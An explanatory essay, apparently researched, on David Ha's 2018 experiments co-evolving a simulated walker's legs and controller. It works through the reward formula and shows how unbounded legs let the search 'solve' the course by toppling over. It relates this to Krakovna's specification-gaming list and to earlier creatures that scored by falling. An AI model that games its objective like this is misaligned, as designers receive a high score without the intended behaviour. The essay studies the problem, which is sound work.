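# David Ha's long-legged walkers: learning a body and its controller together as a case of specification gaming

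## The walking task and how it is scored

David Ha's *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018) describes experiments in which a learning algorithm changes a simulated robot's body along with the way it moves. In his main experiments, Ha, then at Google Brain, limited how much the legs could change. When he removed the limits in a side experiment, the algorithm produced an extremely tall two-legged walker that reached the exit of its course by falling over. This is specification gaming, behavior that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The literal objective here was a short scoring formula from a task that another programmer, Oleg Klimov, had built around a walker with ordinary legs.

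### The walker and its course

Klimov's task, BipedalWalker, is part of OpenAI Gym, a free collection of simulated tasks on which researchers compare learning algorithms. The walker moves from left to right in a two-dimensional physics simulation. Two legs carry its hull, which is the head and body in one piece. Each leg has an upper and a lower part, and four motors drive the hips and knees.

The proportions matter. In *gmgn 0.4.3*, a library that reproduces the environment in the programming language Rust, each leg part is 34 drawing units long, so a whole leg measures 68, and the hull is 64 units from end to end. The knee bends only one way and never quite straightens. The walker starts 180 ground segments short of the exit line, and each segment is 14 units long, which makes the journey 2,520 units, or about 37 leg lengths. (The library copies version 3 of the environment and Ha used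 version 2. Between the two, the version history in Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker*, the current documentation, has only a change to the distance sensors and faster video recording, so the body and the scoring should be the same.)

The normal course has slightly uneven ground and no obstacles. The "hardcore" version adds stumps up to 28 units high, flights of stairs, and pits 56 units deep, most of the length of a leg. The environment generates new random terrain for every attempt, so a walker cannot rely on a memorized sequence of movements.

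### Learning from a score

The walker learns its gait through reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training in which behavior that earns more reward becomes more likely. The reward is a number that the environment returns at every time step, fifty times per simulated second, and training maximizes its total. Training normally adjusts the policy, which is the controller that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Ha's policy for this task was a small neural network with 24 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and 4 outputs, for a total of about 2,800 adjustable numbers.

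*BipedalWalker v2*, Gym's documentation for the version Ha used, lists 24 inputs. Four give the hull's angle, rate of rotation, and horizontal and vertical speed. Ten describe the legs, with an angle and a speed for each hip and knee, and a flag for each leg that switches on when the lower part touches the ground. The other ten are lidar readings, the distances to the ground along rays that fan out from the hull, from straight down to well ahead. The four outputs are numbers between −1 and 1, one per motor. The sign sets the direction the motor turns, and the size sets how much torque it may use.

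The reward depends on the walker's position on the course, but the policy does not receive that position as an input.

One attempt at the course, from start to termination, is an episode (Ha also calls it a "rollout"). Ha (2017) writes an episode as a loop of a few lines of code in *Evolving Stable Strategies*, a blog post about this task and others. The policy receives the sensor readings and returns an action, the simulator advances by one time step and returns a reward, and the loop adds that reward to a running total until the episode ends. The search methods Ha favored used only this total, so two episodes with the same total counted as equally good, however different they would have looked to a person watching.

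### The formula

In words, the rule in Gym is simple. Moving forward earns points, which add up to 300 or more by the far end. Motor torque costs a small amount, and a fall costs 100. The code is more exact. With distances in drawing units, the reward for one time step in *gmgn 0.4.3* works out as

reward = 0.144 × Δx − 5 × Δ|θ| − 0.028 × (|a₁| + |a₂| + |a₃| + |a₄|)

where Δx is how far the hull moved forward during the step, Δ|θ| is how much further it tilted away from level (in radians), and a₁ to a₄ are the four motor commands. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), a paper that generates ever harder courses for the same kind of walker, has a formula with matching coefficients for all three terms, which is some reassurance that the Rust code is a faithful copy.

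Nearly all the points come from the first term, which rewards change in position. A step backward cancels the points from an equal step forward, so the term's total over an episode depends only on where the hull starts and ends. Covering the full course is worth about 364 points, with no separate bonus for reaching the end. *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* reports that one of Ha's walkers with the standard body averaged 347 on the normal course. The 17-point difference is about what one would expect to lose for using the motors.

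The tilt term is only a weak incentive to keep the hull steady. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a walker on a variant of the task with evenly spaced stumps, describes it as a reward for keeping the hull stable. However, this term, too, scores only changes, so a hull that rocks back and forth and ends up level loses nothing overall. Ending the episode tipped over by a quarter turn loses about 8 points, less than the roughly 10 gained by moving forward one leg length.

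With all four motors at full power, the torque penalty is only 0.112 points per time step. But the normal course has a limit of 1,600 time steps, or 32 simulated seconds, and a walker using full power for all of that time would lose 179 points, about half of what it can earn for the journey. A walker that reaches the end with wasteful movements can therefore score well below one that moves efficiently.

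After working out the reward, the code checks whether the episode is over, and it does so in a fixed order:

1. If the hull has touched the ground, or the walker has backed off the left edge of the course, the reward for that time step becomes −100 and the episode ends.
2. Otherwise, if the hull is past the exit line, the episode ends and the reward stands.

A walker finishes if its hull is still in the air when the code first detects it past the line, even if it is about to fall. If the hull hits the ground within that same fiftieth of a second, the code counts it as a fall. The episode ends there, so nothing that would have happened afterward affects the total.

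The penalty for a fall is also the same everywhere on the course. A walker that gets halfway and then falls keeps its 182 points for distance and loses 100. Ignoring torque, a walker that falls a little over a quarter of the way along scores the same as one that stands still until time runs out. Of two attempts that end in a fall, the one that got further scores higher. This is useful early in training, when nearly every attempt ends in a fall and the algorithm needs a way to rank them.

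### What counts as solved

Gym defines solving the task as averaging a reward of 300 over 100 consecutive episodes. A perfect journey is worth about 364 before the torque penalty, which leaves a little room for failure. For example, a walker that earns 345 on a clean run and about 75 when it falls halfway could fall in roughly one episode out of six and still pass.

This is a modest demand on the normal course, but most of what Ha tried in 2017 failed to meet it on the hardcore course. Ha reports in *Evolving Stable Strategies* that PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, averaged 240 to 250 after he had tuned it as well as he could. His own population-based method, which tries out many slightly different policies at once, got only 220 to 230 when it scored each policy on a single random course, because weak policies survived if they drew easy terrain. Averaging each policy's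 score over 16 courses raised the result above 300. As far as Ha knew in October 2017, nobody else had solved the hardcore version. By January 2018 one other programmer had, using a different method.

The threshold for solving a course is a convention. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* counts a course as solved when the walker scores at least 230 points and reaches the far end, on the grounds that such a walker is already reasonably efficient. The designers wanted the walker to finish the course and did not rely on the score alone to ensure this, but the added requirement does not restrict how the walker gets there.

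### What the formula leaves out

The reward formula has no term for steps, gait, which part of the leg is on the ground, or whether the two legs take turns. The simulator detects when a lower leg touches the ground and passes that information to the policy as a sensor reading, but the reward doesn't use it. Only contact with the hull counts as a fall, so a walker may drag a knee along the ground for the whole course with no penalty beyond the one for torque. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* says there are "almost no constraints on agents' behaviors" apart from some encouragement to keep the hull straight and the torque low.

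This is a sensible way to write the rule, because a designer who tried to define walking would have to decide whether skipping counts, and a definition strict enough to exclude odd gaits would probably exclude some good ones. Ha compares the movement of the walker that averaged 347 to "a joyful skip across the terrain".

Leaving walking out of the formula also does no harm with the standard body on a course this long. The simplest alternative to walking is to topple forward. The hull starts about 68 units above the ground, so a stiff fall would carry it roughly one leg length, less than 3% of the way to the exit. That would earn about 10 points and incur a 100-point penalty. A strong lunge would do somewhat better, but no single movement by a body that size would come close to covering 2,520 units. To collect the points, the hull has to stay off the ground for dozens of leg lengths, and the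 practical way to do that with two jointed legs is some form of walking, hopping or running.

Ha had already seen a search exploit a robot's shape to satisfy an objective. In *Evolving Stable Strategies* he describes training a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to cross a room with a ball on its back. He expected it to learn to balance the ball, but the search found a policy that let the ball slide into a hole in the body made for the legs and carried it across there. Ha then made the ball smaller, and the search found a policy that balanced it while walking. In his view, a search driven by an objective will exploit whatever flaws the environment has.

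### Why should the body be fixed?

In the Minitaur experiment, as in most of reinforcement learning, the body was fixed and only the policy could change. *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018) questions that arrangement. Its abstract says that researchers train a policy for an agent "whose design is fixed" and rarely optimize the design for the task. The paper adds that some designers deliberately choose an awkward body to make the search for a policy harder. If the aim is a robot that crosses rough ground well, it is not obvious why the design of its legs should be fixed.

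Ha was motivated partly by embodied cognition, the theory that an organism's body shapes its cognitive abilities. Evolution changes bodies and brains together, and an athlete trains muscles as well as skill. In 1994 Karl Sims used simulated evolution to produce virtual creatures with new body shapes, and researchers in the field called artificial life did further work on evolving bodies. Ha wanted to bring the idea to reinforcement learning researchers through tasks they already knew. He chose BipedalWalker and a four-legged simulated robot called the Ant because so many published results existed that people had a good sense of how hard these tasks were.

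Ha released the paper as a preprint in October 2018 and presented it at that year's reinforcement learning workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The journal *Artificial Life* published it on 1 November 2019.

In the basic version of the BipedalWalker experiment, Ha let one search set the length and width of each leg part together with the policy. He left the hull, the density of the materials, the motors and the scoring formula unchanged.

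## Learning the legs and the controller together

The walker's policy is a list of 2,804 numbers, the weights and biases of its network. Its legs add eight more, a length and a width for each of the four leg parts. Ha joined the two lists into one vector, w, and ran a single search for the w that earns the most reward.

### One vector, one total

At the start of each episode, the program reads the eight body parameters from w and rebuilds the environment so that the walker has legs of that size. The episode then runs as usual, with the other 2,804 numbers as the policy's parameters, and its total reward becomes the score for w.

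The legs keep their size for the whole episode. Ha considered letting the body change mid-episode, which would have given the algorithm more frequent feedback about the legs, but he thought this impractical for realistic problems.

A body parameter is not itself a length. The web version of the paper gives the conversion:

dimension = original dimension × (1 + 0.75 × tanh(wₖ))

Here wₖ is the kth body parameter, and the function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. The factor in brackets therefore stays between 0.25 and 1.75, and wₖ = 0 gives the original dimension. A leg part that was 34 units long can shrink to 8.5 or grow to 59.5, but it can't vanish or reverse direction.

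Ha found that this limit "usually preserves the intention and essence of the original design". It also prevents a walker from getting near the exit by falling forward, because two leg parts at full stretch measure 119 units, less than 5% of the 2,520 units to the exit.

### How the search moves

The search method is a population-based form of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It keeps a probability distribution over w. To make a candidate, it draws each element wⱼ from a normal distribution with its own mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. The mean is the current best guess for that element, and the standard deviation sets how widely candidates spread around it. Because w has 2,812 elements, the search adjusts 5,624 means and standard deviations in total, which Ha collectively calls θ.

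The objective is the average total reward of candidates drawn from the distribution:

J(θ) = E[R(w)] = ∫ R(w) π(w, θ) dw

R(w) is the total reward that a candidate earns and π(w, θ) is the probability density of drawing it. To improve J, the search needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. The simulator provides no derivative of reward with respect to leg length, but the method doesn't need one. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of J is also an average over candidates:

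∇J(θ) = E[R(w) ∇log π(w, θ)]

With N candidates w¹ to wᴺ, the search estimates it as

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) × Σ R(wⁱ) ∇log π(wⁱ, θ)

and then takes a step of size α in that direction, θ → θ + α∇J(θ). For normal distributions the gradient of log π has a simple form. A candidate's reward gets multiplied by

- (wⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ² in the update for the mean, and
- ((wⱼ − μⱼ)² − σⱼ²) / σⱼ³ in the update for the standard deviation.

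The mean moves toward values that did well and away from values that did badly. The standard deviation grows when the better candidates lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, and shrinks when they lie closer.

Ha bases his implementation on a variant called PEPG, as he explains in *Visual Evolution Strategies* (2017), his introduction to these methods. PEPG subtracts a baseline from the rewards and draws candidates in mirrored pairs, one on each side of the mean. For tasks with random terrain, Ha also recommends replacing raw rewards with ranks so that one extreme result cannot dominate an update.

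To illustrate an update with invented numbers, suppose the search is adjusting the length of one leg part, with μ = 0 and σ = 0.5. It draws four candidates and uses their average reward, 310, as the baseline.

| wₖ | Length of part | Reward | Reward − 310 | Multiplier for mean | Multiplier for st. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | 40.2 | 310 | 0 | +1 | −1.5 |
| −0.25 | 27.8 | 300 | −10 | −1 | −1.5 |
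| +0.75 | 50.2 | 340 | +30 | +3 | +2.5 |
| −0.75 | 17.8 | 290 | −20 | −3 | +2.5 |

For the mean, the four products are 0, 10, 90 and 60, which average 40. For the standard deviation, they are 0, 15, 75 and −50, which average 10. With α = 0.001, the mean rises from 0 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.51. The typical length of this part rises from 34 units to about 35, so legs in the next generation are slightly longer on average.

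Even in this small example, the standard deviation would have increased by 0.165 instead of 0.01 without the baseline, simply because all four rewards are large positive numbers.

### A longer leg or a different stride

These formulas do not depend on what each element of w does. If a longer stride would increase the reward, the search can change the network's weights to make the hips swing further, or increase a body parameter to lengthen the legs. Both changes affect the update only through R(w), so the algorithm does not distinguish between improving the walker's gait and changing its body.

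The search also assigns credit crudely. In a real generation, the four candidates in the table would also differ in the other 2,811 elements. The one with the longest leg might have scored 340 because of its controller, and the update would lengthen the leg anyway. Such errors tend to cancel out over many candidates and generations. But because the search draws every element independently, its distribution can't represent that long legs go well with one gait and short legs with another, so the search has to move toward a body and a gait that work together.

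Like Ha, Schaff, Yunis and colleagues, in *Jointly Learning to Construct and Control Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), keep a distribution over designs and shift it toward the better ones. However, they train one controller for all the designs and give it the design parameters as input, so that the controller can adapt its movements to each body. Ha's policy receives no measurements of its legs. Each candidate combines one controller with one body, and the two are scored together.

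### What a run costs

Each generation had 192 candidates, and each candidate attempted the course 16 times on different random terrain, for a total of 3,072 episodes per generation. As in 2017, Ha used the average of the 16 totals as the score, R(w). He trained for 5,000 generations on the normal course (about 15 million episodes) and 10,000 on the hardcore one (about 31 million). He then took the candidate with the best average from the entire run and tested it over 100 episodes.

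Ha ran the same method on the Ant for 3,000 generations. Each of its four legs has three parts, and each part has three adjustable numbers, giving 36 body parameters with the same 75% limit.

### Scores over ten runs

Ha ran each experiment ten times from different random starting points, both with the original body and with body learning. The table gives the average score and standard deviation across runs.

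| Task | Original body | Learned body |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,139 ± 189 | 5,267 ± 631 |
| Walker, normal course | 345 ± 1.3 | 354 ± 2.2 |
| Walker, hardcore course | 300 ± 11.9 | 326 ± 12.7 |

The Ant, which is scored differently from the walker, gained 68%. Its worst run with a learned body (4,427) scored higher than its best run with the original body (3,447).

The nine-point gain on the normal course was small by comparison because there was hardly any room to improve. The original walker lost only about 19 of the roughly 364 points for distance, and the learned one lost about 10. The two sets of runs didn't overlap here either. The worst learned body scored 352 and the best original scored 347.

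On the hardcore course, four of the ten runs with the original body ended below the solving threshold of 300. Only one of the ten runs with a learned body did, at 292, and the other nine all beat the best original-body run. I think this is fairly strong evidence that learning the body helps on this course.

Learning the body too also seems to save time. In the run that Ha describes in detail, the search solved the hardcore course in under 1,400 generations, or 12 hours on a 96-core machine. With the original body it took just under 4,600 generations and 40 hours. The eight extra numbers should slow the search little because they are few next to 2,804, and a body that clears obstacles easily leaves less for the controller to learn.

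The times of 12 and 40 hours each come from a single run that Ha calls representative. Both had the highest final score among the ten runs of their kind, so the times may not be typical.

### Legs at the limit

These are the leg dimensions learned in the detailed runs, as percentages of the original, with length first and width second. Each could range from 25% to 175%.

| Course | Rear upper | Rear lower | Front upper | Front lower |
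|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 169 / 25 | 135 / 25 | 144 / 25 | 56 / 25 |
| Hardcore | 174 / 34 | 173 / 156 | 163 / 29 | 102 / 27 |

On the normal course, all four widths are at the minimum. An upper leg part that was 8 units wide is now 2.0 units wide, which requires a wₖ of about −2.8 or lower. At those values tanh is almost flat, so further changes to wₖ barely affect the leg. On the hardcore course, the rear leg is close to its maximum length, at 118 units out of a possible 119.

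Eleven of the Ant's twelve leg parts also grew longer, to as much as 174% of their original length, and all twelve became thinner, to as little as 25% of their original radius.

Because density is fixed in this simulation, a narrower leg is lighter, and the motors stay as strong as before. The experiment also has no rule for the strength of materials, though Ha mentions that a design firm could add one. A real leg 57 units long and 2 units wide might well snap. The scoring doesn't penalize thinness, so only the 25% floor kept the legs from getting thinner.

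The walker hopped along on these legs and scored an average of 359 on the normal course. On the hardcore course it averaged 335, compared with 313 for the original body. Ha suggests that the thick rear lower leg gave stability and that the smaller front leg helped the walker feel for obstacles ahead. This is plausible, but he did not test it, for example by thinning the rear leg. Another of his ten hardcore runs produced a rear leg whose thigh was larger than its lower part, so the search could find more than one good design.

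### A reward for smaller legs

If the search takes whatever the scoring leaves free, a designer can try putting a price on it. Ha did this in another experiment, where he wanted walkers that used less material. During training he multiplied the reward by

1 + log(original leg area / new leg area)

Legs of the original size leave the reward unchanged. With the natural logarithm, halving the leg area multiplies the reward by about 1.7, and cutting the area to a tenth multiplies it by 3.3. The walker still has to travel, because multiplying a reward of zero gives zero. The rule also multiplies penalties, so smaller legs make the result worse for a walker that falls almost at once and ends with a negative total. The incentive to shrink therefore appears only once the walker can get some way along the course.

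On the normal course, the legs in the detailed run shrank to 8% of their original area. The minimum, with every length and width at 25%, is about 6%. All the widths were at the limit again, and the lengths had dropped to between 30% and 34%, so the walker had legs 22 units long under a hull of unchanged size. It averaged 323 under the ordinary scoring, down from 359 with freely learned legs. Its scores varied by 68 points from episode to episode, while the larger-legged walker's varied by less than one, which suggests that the smaller-legged walker sometimes fell. The average over ten runs was 330.

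Legs that short would have been lower than the tallest stumps on the hardcore course. There the search again cut every width to the minimum but kept much more of the length, between 79% and 139% of the original. The total leg area was 27% of the original, and Ha thought the walker moved more like an insect. Its average score was 312, both in the detailed run and across the ten runs. That is 14 points below the walkers whose legs could grow freely, but 12 above those with the original body.

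## How the walker came to fall instead of walk

The 75% limit kept every walker in the measured runs far too short to reach the exit by falling. Ha warns in the paper that his method may produce unrealistic designs without that limit. He refers readers to examples in "Bloopers", a short section at the end of the web version.

### What Ha reported

Ha introduces the bloopers as "negative results", things he tried that didn't work. He makes two observations about the walker.

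When the search could choose leg dimensions without any constraints, it usually produced longer rear legs early in learning, and the walker tumbled over further along the course, which earned more reward. Ha's word "usually" suggests that he saw this more than once, but he gives no count and doesn't say whether these walkers later learned to walk.

In the second observation, Ha multiplied each original dimension by exp(wₖ) instead of the tanh factor he used in the main experiments. This made it easier for the search to find an extremely tall walker that "solves" the task (Ha's quotation marks) by falling over. The walker lands "at the exit" according to the text and "near the exit" according to the caption.

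Ha reports no leg lengths or scores for either observation. He also doesn't say how many runs produced the tall walker, whether the course was normal or hardcore, or what formula he used before he switched to exp(wₖ). The numbers given below for the fall are therefore idealized estimates, calculated from the constants of the standard task. They assume that the unbounded runs changed only the legs and that each walker starts upright regardless of leg length.

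### How long the legs must be

If the walker falls like a rigid pole pivoting at its feet, its hull follows a quarter circle and lands one leg length ahead of where it started. On the standard body, the hull is about 68 units above the ground and the exit is 2,520 units away, so the walker would need legs about 37 times as long as the originals to cover the whole course in one fall.

These constants come from *gmgn 0.4.3*. AutoML's *CARL Box 2D Environments*, the documentation for a version of the task with adjustable physics, lists the same defaults for the ground segments, gravity and motor torque.

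The table shows what such a fall would score, ignoring torque. The walker gains 0.144 points per unit of distance, loses up to 8 for tilting its hull, and loses 100 for hitting the ground. The second column gives the wₖ that produces each leg length under the exp(wₖ) formula.

| Leg length (× original) | wₖ | Reach of the fall (units) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 68 | −98 |
| 1.75 | 0.56 | 119 | −91 |
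| 5 | 1.61 | 340 | −59 |
| 11 | 2.40 | 748 | 0 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1,360 | 89 |
| 30 | 3.40 | 2,040 | 187 |
| 37 | 3.61 | 2,516 | 256 |
| 38 | 3.64 | past the exit | 357 |

The first two rows correspond to the bounded runs. Growing the legs to the limit raises the score for falling by only 7 points, which still leaves it much worse than standing still. Falling scores the same as standing still when the legs are about 11 times their original length. The 100-point jump in the last row comes from avoiding the fall penalty.

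The rigid pole is a simplification. In the simulator, a foot can slip or lift off and a knee can fold, so the true threshold could be somewhat above or below 37.

### Why exp(wₖ) made it easier

Under the tanh factor, no value of wₖ can make a leg part more than 1.75 times its original length. Under exp(wₖ), a wₖ of only about 3.6 makes it 37 times as long. A linear factor of 1 + wₖ would also have no upper limit, but it would need a wₖ of 36 to reach the same length. This difference matters because the search changes each element of w in small steps. With the standard deviation of 0.5 from the earlier worked example, 3.6 is about 7 standard deviations from the starting point, and 36 is 72.

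The exponential also speeds up growth as the legs get longer. Raising wₖ by 0.1 for both parts of a leg lengthens the leg by about 10%, whatever its current length. At the original size, this adds 7 units of length and 1 point in a fall, while at 20 times that size it adds 143 units and about 21 points. The incentive to grow gets stronger as the legs grow, whereas under tanh it fades as they approach the limit.

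The two parts of a leg don't have to grow together, either. If one part kept its original length, the other would have to be about 73 times its original length, which requires a wₖ of 4.3.

The formula exp(wₖ) is otherwise as sensible as the tanh factor, because it is always positive and gives the original body when wₖ = 0.

### Past the exit before landing

A falling walker avoids the penalty if its hull crosses the exit line in the air. In *gmgn 0.4.3*, the test for finishing uses only the hull's horizontal position, so its height and angle don't matter.

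Take a walker 3,000 units tall, about 44 times the original. As it topples, its hull has moved 2,520 units forward by the time the body leans at 57 degrees. The height of the hull at that moment is

√(3,000² − 2,520²) ≈ 1,628 units

so the episode ends with the hull far above the ground, roughly a second and a half before it would have landed. The walker keeps all 364 points for distance and loses about 5 for tilt, which leaves 359 before torque. By coincidence, this is also what the walker in Ha's detailed run on the normal course scored with its learned legs.

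The walker doesn't need to be much taller than the minimum. Near the end of a fall the hull moves almost straight down, so it covers nearly all of the horizontal distance while it is still some way above the ground. If the walker were 2,521 units tall, one more than the distance to the exit, its hull would cross the line 71 units above the ground.

Torque reduces the score a little. Starting from a lean of 3 degrees, the 3,000-unit walker would take about 12 seconds to reach the line, well within the 32 seconds allowed on the normal course. Running both knee motors at full power for that long, to keep the legs stiff, would subtract about 34 points. The total would be about 325, still above the average of 300 that Gym requires for solving the task.

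A hull that lands just short of the line is penalized for the fall and ends with about 256 points, which isn't enough to solve the task.

The wording in "Bloopers" doesn't make clear whether the walker was penalized for falling. Under the standard rules, a walker is penalized if its hull touches the ground before the line, but if the hull crosses the line in the air, the episode ends before it lands. If Ha meant "landing" literally, his walker probably came down just short of the line and was penalized. If he was describing the fall loosely, it may have scored as well as one that walked. His quotation marks around "solves" would fit either case.

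Random terrain does little to stop a walker from scoring by falling. The first 20 ground segments are always flat, and the walker starts in the middle of them, so its feet can stay there while its hull passes over the rest of the course. A hull hundreds of units up would easily clear even the stumps on the hardcore course. Averaging each candidate's score over 16 courses wouldn't help either, since the same fall works on all of them.

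The policy still has to make the walker fall forward. The left edge of the course is only 140 units behind the start, and if the hull crosses it, the episode ends with the same 100-point penalty.

### Falling pays before walking does

Early in training, nearly every attempt ends in a fall. A candidate with slightly longer legs tends to fall further and score higher, so the search shifts toward longer legs.

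This improvement is available from the first generation and requires little coordination. Two body parameters set the length of a whole leg. To produce walking, the search has to find a combination of the policy's 2,804 parameters that coordinates the legs and keeps the hull up, and most small changes to a policy that can't yet walk don't bring it closer to walking. The search is therefore likely to lengthen the legs first, which matches Ha's first observation that the long rear legs appeared early in training.

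The calculation doesn't explain why the rear leg in particular grew. The bounded runs also tended to produce larger rear legs, which Ha thought helped with walking, so the unbounded search may have been extending the same design.

The calculation also doesn't make the fall inevitable. Until the legs reach about 11 times their original length, a walker that stands still scores higher than one that falls. A search that learned to balance early could stay with that or go on to learn a gait. But once the search has found a fall that clears the exit, there is little to gain from switching to another behavior, because no behavior can earn more than about 364 points and the fall already earns most of them.

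### Legs too long to walk on

Longer legs also make walking harder, because the motors stay the same. Each motor has a maximum torque of 80 in the simulator's units. Holding one of the original legs straight out from the hip takes about 6. A leg 37 times as long and just as wide weighs 37 times as much, and its weight acts 37 times further from the hip. Holding it out would take about 8,000, a hundred times what the motor can supply.

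Thinner legs would help, and without a limit on width the search could make them very thin. If the long leg weighed no more than the original, holding it out would take a torque of about 216. That is still more than the motor can supply, but it could swing the leg part of the way.

The knees are a harder problem because they also have to support the hull, whose weight doesn't change. Even at its straightest, the knee is bent 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. On the original leg, this puts the knee less than 2 units out of line with the hip and foot, and holding up the hull on that leg takes a torque of about 3. On a leg 37 times as long, the same bend puts the knee 63 units out of line, and the torque needed is about 114. One motor can't provide that, even if the leg weighs nothing. The walker couldn't stand on one leg, which it has to do to take a step.

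Falling requires much less of the motors. With both feet on the ground, each knee carries a load of about 57, which is within its limit, and gravity supplies the motion. This works only if the legs are light. Legs this long would probably be heavy enough to fold at the knee if they kept their original width, so a walker that fell stiffly most likely had thin legs, as most of the bounded walkers did.

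A very tall walker would also lose most of the information its sensors normally provide about the ground. The lidar rays in *gmgn 0.4.3* reach only 160 units. The longest legs in the bounded runs kept the hull within that range. From a height of 2,500 units, all ten readings would stay at their maximum until the hull was close to landing, so the policy would have no warning of stumps or pits. This would be a serious handicap for a walker that had to place its feet, but not for one that was falling.

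## Why it is listed as specification gaming, and what it shows about reward design

Ha counted the tall walker among the things that didn't work. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, includes it in a public list of AI systems that earned a high score without doing what their designers wanted.

### The "Long legs" entry

Krakovna started the list in April 2018 with about 30 examples, most of them from older lists, and invited readers to submit more. Two years later it had around 60. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behavior that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They give the everyday example of a student who copies someone else's homework to get the right answers.

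That definition alone would cover many results that are merely bad. In her original blog post, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, Krakovna narrows it to behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A walker that limps to the exit and wastes torque is suboptimal, whereas a fall that clears the exit involves no walking and, by the idealized arithmetic, would score about as well as a good walk.

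The entry is called "Long legs", and Krakovna credits Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, with finding it. An older copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes an agent that could change its own body and grew legs so long that it reached the goal by falling forward. An apparently later version lists the intended goal, "Reach the goal by walking", separately from the misspecified goal, "Reach the goal".

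Both versions leave out that Ha had removed the limits on leg size, which makes it seem that the freedom to change the body was enough to cause the fall. But the search also had that freedom in Ha's main experiments, where it produced working walkers. "Reach the goal" is also slightly inaccurate, because the formula rewarded distance. Longer legs could therefore raise the score well before any walker was tall enough to reach the exit.

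Janelle Shane, who writes about odd AI behavior and gave Ha feedback on his paper, included the missing condition when she retold the story in a 2019 TED talk. She explained that Ha had to set strict limits on the legs, then showed what happened without them. She also placed the fall on the obstacle course, a detail Ha doesn't give.

A reader of Krakovna's post objected that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what the user wants and decides to violate it. This is a reasonable complaint about the wording, and it applies to Ha's walker because his search received one number per candidate and had no information about his intentions. Here "gaming" can only mean the gap between the score and what Ha wanted.

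### Earlier creatures that fell

Falling had also earned high scores in an earlier search of this kind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who use simulated evolution, describes Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994, whose bodies and controllers evolved together. Sims scored his land creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which added a somersault to keep moving.

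It was easier for them to score well by falling than it was for Ha's walker, because they had no set distance to cover and the speed score, as Lehman and colleagues describe it, had no penalty for hitting the ground.

Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before he started measuring. In a related experiment where two creatures competed for a cube, he made taller ones start further back so they couldn't simply fall onto it.

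Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, had more trouble when he bred creatures to jump. He scored them on the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving. So he changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures were very tall and scored nearly ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each was a long pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

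Ha knew when he published his example that a search over body shapes can easily produce a trivial design that exploits its simulation. He cites this collection when he warns about the problem.

### Was the reward wrong?

The later version of the "Long legs" entry treats the reward as the mistake. This view has some merit, since Ha wanted a walker and the formula rewards moving a hull. But the same formula produced walking and hopping both with the original body and with bodies that the search could change within limits, which is hard to explain if the formula was simply wrong.

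A better explanation is that the reward suited a fixed body and failed once the search could choose from a much wider range. A 100-point penalty is enough when a fall earns 10 points, but not when it can earn 364. The rule depended on the walker being about 68 units tall, which nobody had to write down while the height was fixed. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that most false assumptions of this kind are "details that simply never occurred to the designer". They count the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward, so in their terms Ha changed the specification when he removed the limits on the body, even if the reward formula stayed the same.

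Ha's evidence for this is suggestive but limited, since he reported the unbounded runs only briefly and without scores. The arithmetic of the fall makes the explanation more convincing than his report alone does.

One could also argue that nothing went wrong. Krakovna and colleagues write that an unexpected way to maximize the objective is a good sign if the aim is to test a learning algorithm. They compare such behavior with AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised human experts and helped the DeepMind program win a game of Go against Lee Sedol. They see desirable surprises and gaming as two ends of a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart.

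Similarly, Ha writes that a large ball would easily outperform the best two-legged walker by rolling forward, but would be no use to a game designer who wanted to adjust the proportions of an existing character.

The ball is a better solution than the tower, though. On a course twice as long, the ball could keep rolling, but the tower would need legs twice as long. The ball fails only because the designer wanted something with legs. The tower can't keep moving, but this doesn't affect its score because the course ends at the exit line. It's hard to think of a use for the tower outside this scoring system.

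In milder cases, the designer's intent decides whether a behavior counts as specification gaming. Ha counts his 359-point walker as a success even though it hops. But Krakovna's list includes a simulated human body that learned to hop and dive, because its designers wanted it to run like a person.

People can disagree about the tower too. On her blog, AI Weirdness (2019), Shane describes a robot-building contest at the 2019 TED conference. Each team had four weak motors and about an hour to build something that could reach a finish line one meter away. Her team built a tower that would fall onto the line. The organizer, Simone Giertz, noticed that the rules didn't require every part of a robot to cross, and let the tower compete without settling whether this was legal. The tower missed the line by an inch, and a robot that waddled on foam flippers won.

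### Why this isn't goal misgeneralization

One copy of Krakovna's list has the wrong heading, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, which is the name of a different problem. Shah, who found the "Long legs" example, later led research on goal misgeneralisation.

In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that this can happen even when the specification is correct. In their example, an agent must visit colored spheres in the right order, and it learns to do this by following an expert. After training, the researchers replace the expert with one that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent follows the replacement and loses points.

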